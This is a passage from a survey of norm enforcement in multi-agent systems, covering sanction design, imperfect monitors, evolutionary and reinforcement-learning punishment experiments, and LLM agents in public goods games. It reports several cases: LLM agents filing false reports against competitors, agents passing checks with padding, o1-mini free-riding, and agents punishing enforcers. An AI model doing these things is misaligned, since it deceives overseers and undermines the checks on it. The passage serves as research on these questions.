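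In 2006, Grossi and colleagues thought software needed only one level of enforcement, because the designer of an institution also programs its enforcing agents. They added that this might change if institutions began delegating enforcement to outside agents. Ye and Steinhardt tested such a system, in which LLM agents report one another, and found that badly behaved agents filed false reports against their competitors.

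The effect of a sanction depends on the agent that receives it. According to Grossi and colleagues, prison has no useful equivalent for software, and probation fails with agents that do not treat it as a warning. An institution can instead limit what an agent does next, for example with a ban, or act in the agent's name, for example by paying its debts from a deposit. A simple reactive program handles a ban like any other obstacle, and any pressure to improve falls on its developer. A program that reasons about norms counts a fine as a cost and may decide that the violation is worth it.

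Bench-Capon describes the same effect in libraries. Some readers willingly pay a fine to keep a book longer, and the library may welcome the money, so the fine works as a fee. That is acceptable for overdue books, but it would be dangerous to treat a fine for entering an occupied tunnel the same way.

In older programming languages for norms, a sanction was either part of the norm it enforced or another obligation. NPL(s), the language of Yan and colleagues, makes each sanction rule a separate object with its own conditions, and different norms can share the same rule. When an agent misses a deadline, its obligation changes from "active" to "unfulfilled", and the interpreter checks the conditions of the attached sanction rule. If they hold, the interpreter records that a sanction is due. Something else, such as another agent, must read that record and carry out the sanction.

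Yan and colleagues applied the language to a laboratory plant that fills bottles with liquids such as yogurt and milk. A valve agent estimates how fast the liquid flows, a unit agent runs the filling station, and a plant agent hands out orders. Badly filled bottles lower the valve agent's rating. If the rating falls below a threshold, the unit agent instructs the valve agent to correct its estimate. After three violations in a row, it instructs the valve agent to start a cleaning cycle. If a unit agent commits five violations in a row, the plant agent stops giving it orders and calls for a human to repair the station.

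These sanctions are graduated, but most repair a fault rather than penalise anyone. A clogged valve underfills bottles because of a mechanical fault, so deterrence has no role here. The program includes a detector, an evaluator and an executor, but no controller or legislator. Yan and colleagues left trials on the plant itself to later work, so it is still unknown whether the sanctions improve filling.

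### What a monitor can observe

The level in a bottle is easy to measure. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues suggest different methods for norms that are harder to check.

| What the monitor has to establish | Difficulty | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a user has the right to appoint another user | None | Check every time |
| Whether a buyer made a bid before leaving the auction house | Searching all the logs is slow | Keep a running list of each buyer's bids |
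| Any fact that takes too much time or computing power to check constantly | Cost | Check at quiet times, on a schedule or at random |
| Whether the data in a criminal register are correct | The system lacks the knowledge | Delegate to a person or agent who has it |
| Whether two auctioneers exchanged a secret message | The system cannot observe it | Look for observable signs |

*Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) works out which norm can still be enforced when the monitor cannot observe enough. In its example, the speed limit is 60 miles per hour and cars drive at 60, 70 or 80, but the camera registers only whether a car is going faster than 70. The monitor reports a violation for a car at 80. Its verdict for a car at 60 or 70 is "undefined", because the camera gives the same reading for both, so it can never confirm that a driver complied.

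Alechina and colleagues replace such a norm with a weaker one that the monitor can apply without error and that misses as few violations as possible. Here the weaker norm forbids driving faster than 70. Drivers at 70 go unpunished, but catching them with this camera would mean fining drivers at 60 as well. A road authority faces a similar choice between buying a few accurate cameras, which can enforce the true limit near each camera, and many cheap ones, which can enforce a looser limit along more of the road.

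Alechina and colleagues argue that agents need to know which norm is actually in force to decide rationally whether to comply. If an agent knows that the speed camera will not catch it driving at 70, no fine, however large, will make it slow down.

Observable signs can also be poor substitutes for what a norm is meant to secure. Alechina and colleagues mention a university that requires lecturers to return feedback by a deadline. Software can check that a message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text on each part of the work, but it can't easily judge whether the text is proper feedback, so an agent could pass the check with padding.

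Somebody also has to pay for monitoring. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, propose rewarding agents for watching one another, funded by the fees agents pay to use the system. All users then share the cost, which makes it harder to leave monitoring to others.

### Language models as monitors

A language model can apply a norm written in ordinary words, including one that needs some judgement. *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on 80 short stories about a family, asking whether anyone had violated each of ten household norms. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three human judges in 86% of cases. But it missed 51% of the violations the judges found, and reported a violation in 4% of the cases where they found none.

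These figures imply that only about a fifth of the cases were violations, so a monitor that always answered "no violation" would have scored nearly 80%. They also imply that about a quarter of the violations GPT-4 reported were false positives. That share would be larger in a society where violations were rarer. If one case in fifty were a violation, the same error rates would make four out of five reports wrong.

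Some errors probably came from missing information. One norm required the person nearest the phone to answer it, but the models had no floor plan of the house, and GPT-4 scored 70% on that norm. He and colleagues also counted the answer "cannot be determined" as "no violation". A monitor that does this treats all undecided cases as compliant. GPT-4 did better on prohibitions (90%) than on obligations (83%), perhaps because an omission leaves less evidence in a story.

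Later models are far more capable than GPT-4, but measurements of them as monitors are not directly comparable. In 2026, Ye and Steinhardt reported that their monitor, GPT-5-mini, had 81 to 89% agreement with a judge built on GPT-5.4, rather than with people. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) extends the testing to models that take images as well as text, which a monitor working from camera footage would need to do. For enforcement, the two error rates matter more than overall agreement, because missed violations weaken deterrence and false positives lead to compliant agents being punished.

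### Revising sanctions while the system runs

Even with a perfect monitor, the designer has to decide how large each fine should be. In *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz automate this decision, along with the review at the end of the enforcement cycle. They simulated cars on a two-lane ring road with a speed limit and a minimum distance between cars. The system's two objectives were short trips and few halted cars.

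Each of the two norms could carry a fine of 0, 1, 2 or 3, set separately for two traffic conditions (40 cars with an obstacle on the road, or 80 cars without one), which gives 256 combinations of fines. One type of driver would pay up to 2 to violate either norm, a second would pay up to 1, and two others would pay nothing. If the four types are equally common, a fine of 1 leaves half of the drivers with a reason to violate the norm, a fine of 2 leaves a quarter, and a fine of 3 leaves none.

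The highest fine makes every driver comply, but this does not always produce the best traffic. The system uses a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of different events depend on one another, to learn whether the objectives are more likely to be met when drivers obey each norm or when they violate it. It then raises or lowers the fines based on what it has learned and on the estimates of what drivers would pay.

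Dell'Anna and colleagues compared six revision methods in 12 experiments, which varied the mix of drivers, the speed limit and the minimum distance. The most reliable method calculates how far violations of both norms need to change together. It needed about 12 revisions on average even in its slowest experiments. In the hardest experiment, where only three of the 256 combinations met the target, it tried about 5% of the combinations.

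A random search without repeats would find one of the three working combinations after about 64 attempts on average, or a quarter of the total. Dell'Anna and colleagues give the average as 98.8% of the total, but that is the worst case. The method is still about five times faster than random search in that experiment. In one of the easy experiments, where 84 combinations worked, random search would need about two revisions, roughly as many as the method.

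The simulation assumed perfect monitoring, accurate estimates of the drivers' preferences, and preferences that never change. Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest that a system could ask agents for their preferences before admitting them, or learn them from behaviour. If asked, an agent that would pay 2 to speed has a reason to say it would pay nothing, because the system would then expect a fine of 1 to stop it.

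The choice of objectives also affects which norms the system enforces, because the system can switch off a norm by setting its fine to zero. Neither objective measures accidents, so the system could stop fining cars for driving too close together if that kept traffic moving.

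## Experiments with programmed and reinforcement-learning agents

In Dell'Anna and colleagues' traffic simulation, each driver had a fixed price at which it would violate a norm. Other researchers use agents whose behaviour changes over time, either because successful agents leave more copies of themselves or because each agent learns from its own results. They test whether punishment can establish a norm among agents that start without one, and whether the norm lasts.

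### Axelrod's norms game

Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, published the best-known of these experiments in 1986. Twenty agents take turns deciding whether to cheat. An agent that cheats gains 3 points, and each of the other 19 loses 1. Before deciding, the agent learns the probability that any given agent will see it cheat, which the program draws at random between 0 and 1. An agent that sees the cheating can punish the cheat, in which case the cheat loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2.

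Two traits, boldness and vengefulness, determine what an agent does. It cheats whenever its boldness is greater than S. When it sees another agent cheat, it punishes that agent with a probability equal to its vengefulness. Each trait has one of eight evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and the starting values are random.

Suppose S is 0.1 and an agent with a boldness of 2/7 cheats. On average, 1.9 of the other agents see it. If all of them are fully vengeful, the cheat can expect to lose 17.1 points and gain only 3. If their vengefulness is only 1/7, the cheat can expect to lose 2.4 points, which is less than the 3 it gains.

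After four rounds, a new generation replaces the old one. Agents that scored at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies, those at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. Three binary digits encode each trait, and each digit has a 1% chance of flipping during copying, which gives about one mutation per generation.

Penalties in this game lower the scores of bold agents, so those agents leave fewer copies, but no agent learns from being penalised. Punishing also lowers the punisher's score, so second-order free riders, which leave the punishing to others, leave more copies. Vengefulness therefore tends to decline, and once it is low, bold agents score higher. Axelrod ran the game five times for 100 generations each. The runs ended in three quite different ways, but he concluded that the norm against cheating would usually collapse, leaving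 agents with high boldness and low vengefulness.

Axelrod then added a metanorm, under which an agent that sees cheating and does not punish it risks punishment itself. Each of the 18 remaining agents notices the omission with probability S and punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. As before, the punisher loses 2 points and the punished agent loses 9. With this rule, the norm held in all five runs. He concluded that metanorms can prevent cheating if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

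### Longer runs and different parameters

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both versions of Axelrod's model and ran each 1,000 times for up to a million generations. Without the metanorm, the norm collapsed in almost every run, as Axelrod had expected. With the metanorm, the norm was in place in nearly all runs after 100 generations, but it usually collapsed in the long run. The starting conditions did not affect the long-run outcome, because mutation can turn any population into any other.

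The cause is the weakness in metanorms that Sigmund and colleagues describe. While nobody cheats, vengefulness can fall by chance. If an agent then happens to cheat, few others punish it, and its boldness spreads.

Galan and Izquierdo also changed the model's settings, one at a time.

| Change to the game with metanorms | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|
| No change | Usually collapsed, but slowly |
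| Mutation ten times rarer | Collapsed much sooner and recovered less often |
| Cost and severity of punishing non-punishers cut to a tenth | Collapsed quickly and did not recover |
| Survivors chosen by contests between random pairs | Collapsed quickly and almost never recovered |
| Gain from cheating raised from 3 to 10 | Held in almost all runs |

Axelrod's original payoffs were extreme. In one round, an agent could gain 3 points by cheating but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. Galan and Izquierdo consider the smaller penalties more realistic, since people may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting but seldom at those who don't grumble. The rule for choosing which agents survive is more arbitrary. Axelrod's verbal argument requires only that successful agents leave more copies. Several rules meet that requirement, but the result depends on which one the programmer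 picks.

A greater temptation to cheat can protect the norm, because agents can notice who has stopped punishing only if some cheating continues. In a fully vengeful population with the original payoffs, an agent with the lowest boldness above zero falls behind the others by about 1.2 points per round, so it soon dies out. When cheating gains 10 points, the same agent falls behind by only about 0.15, and enough bold agents survive for punishment to continue. Galan and Izquierdo found much the same effect when they made the punishment for cheating milder. An operator could perhaps get this benefit without real harm by occasionally staging violations and checking that the enforcers respond.

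The result also depends on a single trait controlling how agents punish both cheats and those who let cheats go. If the two kinds of punishment could vary separately, agents that obeyed the norm without enforcing it would do better than the enforcers, and Galan and Izquierdo think the norm would be unlikely to last.

Galan and Izquierdo point out that nothing in the model ties a generation to a length of real time, so the long-run result could have practical meaning even though human institutions rarely stay unchanged for a million generations. The case is stronger for software, because a million generations is four million rounds, and a busy market of programs could complete that many transactions quickly.

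### Telling the violator which norm it broke

A penalty in Axelrod's game is only a loss of points. Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues, in *Dynamic Sanctioning for Robust and Cost-Efficient Norm Compliance*, argue that people who penalise one another usually also make clear that the behaviour broke a norm. They call a loss alone "punishment" and a loss with this message "sanction". Since "sanction" can mean any response to a violation, "explained punishment" is a clearer name for the combination.

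Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2013), in *Punish and Voice*, tested the difference on 144 students at the University of Valencia. The students played a public goods game in groups of four for 30 rounds, and each player received 20 tokens per round. The first and last ten rounds had no punishment or messages. In the middle ten, a third of the groups could buy punishment points, each of which cost 1 token and took 3 from the target. Another third could send a free message stating how much one should contribute and giving one of three reasons: that everyone would be better off, that it was the right thing to do, or that there would be consequences otherwise. The remaining groups could do both.

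| Average contribution | Punishment only | Message only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–10, plain game | 6.25 | 8.33 | 8.23 |
| Rounds 16–20, with the options | 10.65 | 9.90 | 14.46 |
| Rounds 21–30, plain game | 3.75 | 5.05 | 9.08 |

Groups that could both send messages and punish contributed the most and rarely needed to punish, assigning an average of 0.16 punishment points per member, compared with 1.24 in groups that could only punish. As a result, they earned 31% more than the punishment-only groups over the middle ten rounds. They were also the only groups to earn more in these rounds than in the first ten. Messages alone worked about as well as messages with punishment for five rounds and then lost their effect, probably because people saw others ignoring the messages without consequences.

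The groups with punishment alone happened to start about two tokens lower, so the raw gap overstates the benefit of explaining. Between the first ten rounds and rounds 16–20, contributions rose by 4.4 tokens in groups with punishment alone and by 6.2 in groups with both punishment and explanation. The difference was larger after these options were removed. Groups that had had both still contributed slightly more than at the start, while the other groups contributed 2.5 to 3.3 tokens less than at the start.

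Each treatment had only twelve groups, and the overall difference between treatments in rounds 16–20 had a p-value of 0.07, which is suggestive but not strong evidence. Andrighetto and colleagues also acknowledge a conflicting result from Marco Janssen and co-workers, who let participants talk freely and found that cooperation lasted longer after communication alone than after communication with punishment.

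The simulation by Villatoro and colleagues applies the same distinction to programmed agents. The agents are paired at random to play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and can then penalise a partner that defected. An agent's probability of cooperating depends on the points that cooperating has earned it and on the norm's salience. Salience is the agent's estimate of how important the norm currently is in the group, which it updates from what it sees others do. An agent recognises the norm after hearing at least two messages about it and seeing ten acts that comply with it or defend it. From then on, the penalties it imposes include an explanation.

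Both kinds of punishment produced cooperation when the penalty was 5 points, but only explained punishment did when it was 3. A 3-point penalty leaves a lone defector with 2 points instead of the 3 it would have earned by cooperating, so the penalty should deter defection if punishment is certain. However, agents in this model do not punish every defection.

Explained punishment also required a smaller total of penalties. The number of penalties multiplied by their size averaged 7.9 points per time step, compared with 24.4 for bare punishment. This is a reduction of about two thirds, although Villatoro and colleagues put it at 32%, which is the share that remained. When agents could adjust the size of the penalty to the number of defectors, the averages fell to 4.3 points for explained punishment and 10.9 for bare punishment. Under bare punishment, however, this adjustment set off a cycle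 in which penalties shrank as defections became rarer, making defection profitable again.

Villatoro and colleagues then added newcomers that defected. When punishment came with an explanation, the population still cooperated at a high rate after 200 of them joined, but without the explanation, 100 were enough to end cooperation.

These results follow in part from how the designers built the agents. Seeing, imposing or receiving a punishment raises salience by a weight of 0.99 if the punishment is explained and 0.33 if it is not. Villatoro and colleagues tuned these weights with data from experiments on people, not software. A simulation like this can show that agents that respond to explanations in this way will cooperate at lower cost, but not that a given trading program responds in this way. A program without anything like salience would lose the same points and change its behaviour to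 the same extent with or without the explanation.

*Distributed Punishment as a Norm-Signalling Tool* (Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2012) compares people with two kinds of program. Each human participant played in a group with three programmed players, without being told that they were programs. Punishment reduced the participant's payoff to zero whether one, two or three players imposed it, but people cooperated most when all three did. Since the loss was the same in each case, Villatoro and colleagues suggest that people see joint punishment as defending a norm and punishment by one player as self-interested. Agents that track a norm's salience showed the same pattern, but less strongly.

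The other programs had no representation of norms and used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns to prefer those that earn it more reward. With three punishers, they cooperated at rates similar to but somewhat lower than people's. A heavy enough loss can therefore produce most of the cooperation in such agents without any message. The published summary does not include the number of participants or any statistical test, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

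### Replacing punishments with messages and hints

Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, gave reinforcement-learning agents milder ways to react to a violation. Their system, Nest, simulates an epidemic among 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start, that move between home, a park, a café and a clinic. The norm forbids infected agents to be in public places. The punishment is forced quarantine, which subtracts 1 from the agent's reward.

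Agents can also send a message about what happens to violators, and the recipient treats it as half a punishment. A hint, such as coldness towards someone who is sniffling, counts as 30% of a punishment. In the society that uses hints, an agent can also immediately lose 0.5 points, which represents guilt. Another society has guilt but no expectation of later punishment.

To make the comparison fair, Tzeng and colleagues kept the total amount of feedback the same across societies. In the society with only punishments, 38% of encounters led to a punishment. In the mixed societies, 20% led to a punishment and 18% to a milder reaction. The table shows averages over 20 runs.

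| Society | Infected agents staying at home | Vaccinated | Dead | Goal satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reactions | 61% | 82% | 41% | 0.19 |
| Punishment only | 96% | 37% | 20% | 0.26 |
| Punishment and messages | 95% | 35% | 21% | 0.26 |
| Punishment and guilt | 95% | 33% | 29% | 0.23 |
| Punishment, guilt and hints | 99% | 94% | 2% | 0.31 |

Replacing nearly half of the punishments with messages barely reduced compliance. This result is more modest than that of the Valencia experiment, where messages raised contributions, but those messages were used in addition to punishments.

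The society with hints did best on every measure, and Tzeng and colleagues conclude that agents responding to hints adopt norms faster. But compliance with the norm can hardly explain why so few agents in that society died, since at least 95% of infected agents stayed at home in every society with enforcement. Vaccination rates varied much more between societies, and no norm required agents to get vaccinated.

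False positives may partly explain why vaccination was so much lower with punishment than with no reactions at all. In this simulation, a healthy agent looks ill to others one time in five, so it risks quarantine when it goes to the clinic to be vaccinated. It is unclear whether false positives also explain the high vaccination rate with hints. Tzeng and colleagues gave the societies with hints and with messages the same 20% chance of punishment, but once behaviour had settled, the society with hints had fewer forced quarantines (an average of 0.00, compared with 0.02).

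The weights matter here too, because a hint brings an immediate loss as well as the expectation of a later one, while a message brings only the expectation. Tzeng and colleagues report that the trends stayed the same when they changed the parameters. The simulation also assumes that all communication is honest and that agents always understand it.

### How a pointless rule helped agents enforce a useful one

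In Nest, the designers decided what each reaction was worth to the agent receiving it. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also fixed the rewards in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, but their agents had to learn everything else, including how to punish. Each agent started with no concept of a norm or a violation. It saw only the coloured pixels around it and could move, turn or fire a beam.

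Eight agents at a time collect berries, worth 4 points each, in a small two-dimensional world. Berries of one colour are poisonous. A hundred time steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, the berries it collects start to yield only 1 point each. By then it has usually eaten many others, so it can hardly tell which one caused the drop. Agents can also fire a beam at each other, which makes the shooter lose 20 points and the target 35.

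Köster and colleagues compared three sets of rules:

- With no rules, nothing marks an agent that eats a poisonous berry, and punishing never pays.
- With the useful rule, an agent that eats a poisonous berry changes colour in the eyes of the others, and whoever hits it with the beam gains 15 points instead of losing 20.
- With the pointless rule added, eating one kind of harmless berry has the same consequences.

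The agents never learned to avoid the poison without rules, but they did with the useful rule, because a loss of 35 points soon after eating is much easier to connect with the berry than a weaker harvest later on. Once the agents had learned to enforce the rule, the group earned more than it did without rules, even though each justified punishment lowered its total by 20 points.

Adding the pointless rule raised the group's earnings further for part of the training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods and compared 15 populations under each set of rules. In the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, populations with both rules earned significantly more than those with only the useful one. The differences, calculated from the reported test statistics, were large, at about 1.4, 1.2 and 0.9 standard deviations. The first two remain significant after correcting for the ten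 comparisons. The pointless rule brought no significant benefit in the other periods.

Late in training, populations with two forbidden berries ate fewer forbidden berries in total than those with one. The order in which agents learn skills explains why. They first stop firing at unmarked agents, which loses points for both sides. Next they get better at finding and hitting marked agents, and they learn to avoid forbidden berries only once punishment is reliable. Enforcing any rule takes the same skill, since the agent has to spot a mark, approach and fire, but agents must learn to avoid each berry separately. A second forbidden berry causes more violations early on, so agents get more practice at enforcement and then learn to avoid the poisonous berry sooner.

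Differences between populations fit this account. When only the useful rule was in force, populations that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth (correlation −0.79). When the pointless rule was added, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and not significant, perhaps because nearly all of those populations punished a lot.

To check what individual agents had learned, Köster and colleagues also tested each one outside the group, in an otherwise empty room with a single berry or a single marked agent. Agents trained with the pointless rule were quicker to punish and more likely to leave the poisonous berry alone. This makes it less likely that the earlier pattern was a side effect of agents reacting to one another.

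This world lacks two difficulties of real enforcement. The colour change is a perfect monitor, and punishing a marked agent earns as much as almost four berries, so there is no second-order free riding. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied a "hefty reward" for punishing and did not show that punishment would arise without it. For software designers, the useful finding is probably that enforcers need practice, which they could get in training without a pointless rule that remains in force afterwards.

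### Learning what the norm is

Köster and colleagues decided in advance which berries were forbidden. The agents in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* have to work out for themselves what their group disapproves of, from a public record of who punished whom. Whenever agent i is close enough to agent j to hit it with the beam, the system adds an entry

(i, j, c, z)

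where c is what agent i saw and z is 1 if it fired and 0 if it did not. Agents change colour according to their recent behaviour, so an observer can judge another agent without having seen what it did. Eugene Vinitsky and co-workers compare this to meeting a child with chocolate on its face after a cookie has disappeared.

Each agent uses these entries to train a classifier that predicts whether the group would approve or disapprove of what the agent is seeing. The agent also has a built-in motive to punish whatever the group disapproves of. At first there is no norm, and agents fire more or less at random. If they hit one kind of behaviour more often, the classifiers learn the pattern, the agents punish that behaviour more, and the new entries strengthen the pattern.

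Vinitsky and co-workers call this a bandwagon effect. It gives agents a reason to cooperate, and to do so in the same way as the others, which matters when agents prefer different ways of cooperating. In two simulated social dilemmas, groups of these agents did less free riding and earned more per agent. But because the norm depends on early chance events, a group can settle on a worse one than it might have reached. Boyd and Richerson's result that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour thus applies to learning agents as well.

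The design suits markets in which competing companies run the agents. Many earlier methods for getting learning agents to cooperate require every agent to see the others' rewards, which may be trade secrets or depend on private user data. In this design, the agents share only the record of punishments. People can take part too, since a human driver cannot publish a reward signal but can punish a self-driving car by honking at it or leaving a one-star review.

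However, the record counts every failure to punish as approval. Suppose ten drivers see a car cut in and only one honks. The record would show one disapproval and nine approvals, even if the other nine drivers were annoyed but did not bother to honk. Second-order free riding would therefore both weaken enforcement and teach newcomers that cutting in is acceptable. Agents could also punish dishonestly to shape the record, much as the agents Ye and Steinhardt tested filed false reports against competitors.

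The built-in motive to punish is meant to prevent this silence. A designer who controls all the agents can install it, but in an open market each operator decides whether to include it. The operators, rather than the agents, then face the problem of who will bear the burden of punishing.

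## Experiments in which language-model agents punish one another

LLM agents can be motivated to punish even if no designer gives them a motive, because they learn habits from human text, in which people often punish one another. Researchers therefore test the agents in games that people have already played and compare the agents' results with those of people.

### Punishment among people

Most of these comparisons go back to an experiment that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002. Players of a public goods game could pay to reduce one another's earnings, although they gained nothing from it. Cooperation flourished with this option and broke down without it.

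Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, repeated the experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The payoffs matched the earlier four-player example, and each punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the punished player. Players did not learn who had punished them. The table shows average contributions in six of the cities.

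| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In five of the 16 cities, punishment made no significant difference to contributions. Players in those cities punished free riders, but many also punished people who had contributed as much as they had, or more. Contributions were lower in cities where players did this more often (correlation −0.90). A free rider who expects to be punished even after contributing has little reason to start contributing. Revenge is a likely motive, since players who had just been punished were more inclined to punish cooperators in the next round.

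Results from people do not provide a single benchmark for language-model agents. *Punishment*, a review of the field, cites a comparison of 18 societies in which the option to punish helped more in wealthy, high-trust societies. The comparison also found signs that journals favour studies in which punishment works.

### Choosing between a group with sanctions and one without

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let LLM agents choose between a group with sanctions and a group without, as Özgür Gürerk and colleagues had done with people in 2006. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group and then contributed up to 20 tokens to its pot, which grew by 60% and was shared equally among the members. Members of the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 further tokens on rewarding or punishing one another. Each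 token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. The agents could not talk, and their labels changed every round, so none of them could take revenge on a particular agent.

When all seven agents are in one group, each token contributed returns about 0.23 tokens to the agent that contributed it. An agent that withholds all 20 tokens therefore gains about 15.4. If each of the other six spends one token to punish it, the agent loses 18.

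| Players | Average contribution | Joined the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk's study) | 18.3 | 93% | 1.66 | near 0% by the end |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
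| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

The last five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. They contributed less than the other four models, and o1-mini's contributions fell towards zero over time. To explain its choices, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing maximised its own payoff where nobody could enforce cooperation. This is the textbook analysis of the game, which is correct for a selfish player in a single round.

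The contrast is clear in these data, but reasoning itself may not be the cause. All five reasoning models came from OpenAI, and o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort had only one run each, compared with five for the others. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and current models are far more capable.

All the models used more rewards than punishments, whereas people did the opposite. In this game, a reward moves a token from one agent to another and leaves the group's total unchanged, while each punishment token reduces that total by four. Even Llama's agents used some punishment. With their average contribution, they would have earned about 51.2 tokens per round if nobody had punished, but they earned 46.8. Under the game's formulas, that difference corresponds to roughly one punishment token per agent per round. In the single run of o3-mini at high effort, agents earned 37.0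 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

It is harder to tell whether the threat of punishment kept contributions up. Agents chose their own group, so a model inclined to cooperate might both join the group with sanctions and contribute a lot, without either causing the other. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also varied the penalties, in single runs. Llama's agents contributed 18.8 when a punishment token took 1 token from its target instead of 3, and 18.5 when it cost the punisher 3 tokens instead of 1. Both figures are almost the same as the original 18.7, which suggests that Llama's agents would have contributed anyway. The agents' stated reasons fit this reading, since among the models whose cooperation grew, only 13.5% of explanations for a contribution mentioned avoiding punishment or retaliation, while 91.5% mentioned fostering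 cooperation.

Sanctions were not enough to produce high contributions from o3-mini agents at medium reasoning effort. The agents always joined the group with sanctions and punished fairly often, but they kept contributing about half their tokens.

### A test in which punishment lowered contributions

A more direct test is to run the same game with and without punishment, as Herrmann and colleagues did. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) did this with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models. A "level-k" player thinks through k steps of reasoning about what the others will do. Teo argues that these models use a fixed level set by the type of game, instead of working it out as they play.

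Punishment raised last-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens among people, but slightly lowered them among models of every size.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Last-round contribution without punishment | With punishment | Extra punishment received per extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
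| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

Part of the difference comes from how people and models play the game without punishment. People's contributions fall from round to round, so punishment can raise them by preventing that decline. The models' contributions mostly stayed level or rose, and by the last round they were well above people's. They could still have risen further, but only the largest model had room for a gain of twelve tokens, and barely.

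The last column of the table shows whom the agents punished. At three model sizes, agents that contributed more also received more punishment. In most of Herrmann's cities, by contrast, people punished cooperators less the more those cooperators contributed, though in some cities they punished high contributors as harshly as low ones. The largest model mostly punished low contributors, as a designer would want.

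Revenge does not seem to explain the punishment of high contributors. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. Teo adds that the pattern was already present in the first round, before anyone could have a grievance. That is true of the models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, but the 7-billion-parameter model punished low contributors in the first round, and its tendency to punish high contributors appears only when all rounds are taken together.

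Teo cautions that the tendency to punish high contributors needs replication, because it changed direction between model sizes and shifted a lot with the wording of the prompt. Teo also notes that the agents answered in free text, and the software recorded zero punishment whenever it could not find a number in the answer, so the true amount of punishment was at least as high as reported. Teo thinks this barely affects the measures of targeting and retaliation, though false zeros scattered at random would pull a correlation towards zero.

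Teo says that the paper reproduces every prompt the agents received. The punishment prompt lists the current round's contributions but no history, so an agent deciding whom to punish apparently could not see whether anyone had punished it before, which would have made retaliation impossible. None of the contribution prompts mentions that punishment will follow. If the agents had no other information, they could learn of the threat only from a drop in their earnings, and the experiment provides little evidence about deterrence.

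### Punishment over several generations

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes two earlier studies of whether a habit of punishing spreads. In the first, by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024), twelve copies of a model decided over twelve rounds how much to give one another. The half that earned more survived into the next generation, and newcomers wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' advice and scores.

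In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, giving increased over ten generations among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined among those running GPT-4o. When the researchers let agents give up some of their own resources to punish others, Claude's agents did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher. Under the same rules, agents running Gemini 1.5 Flash punished too much and lost resources.

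In the second study, also from 2024, Ilya Horiguchi and co-workers found that LLM agents could develop Axelrod's metanorm of punishing those who fail to punish cheats. But in two of ten runs with agents prompted to be very bold and very vengeful, nearly all the agents cheated, and those that punished cheating were themselves punished. Horiguchi and co-workers think the other agents saw such punishment as "behavior that disrupted order".

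Axelrod's programs could not have punished an agent for enforcing the rules, because they could punish only cheats and those who let cheats go. An LLM agent judges for itself what counts as an offence, so once cheating is normal, it can treat the enforcer as the violator, and punishment then protects cheating. This outcome is consistent with Boyd and Richerson's result that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour. It occurred in two of ten runs, which is too little data to estimate how often it would happen, and the agents had extreme instructions.

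### When agents write the norm themselves

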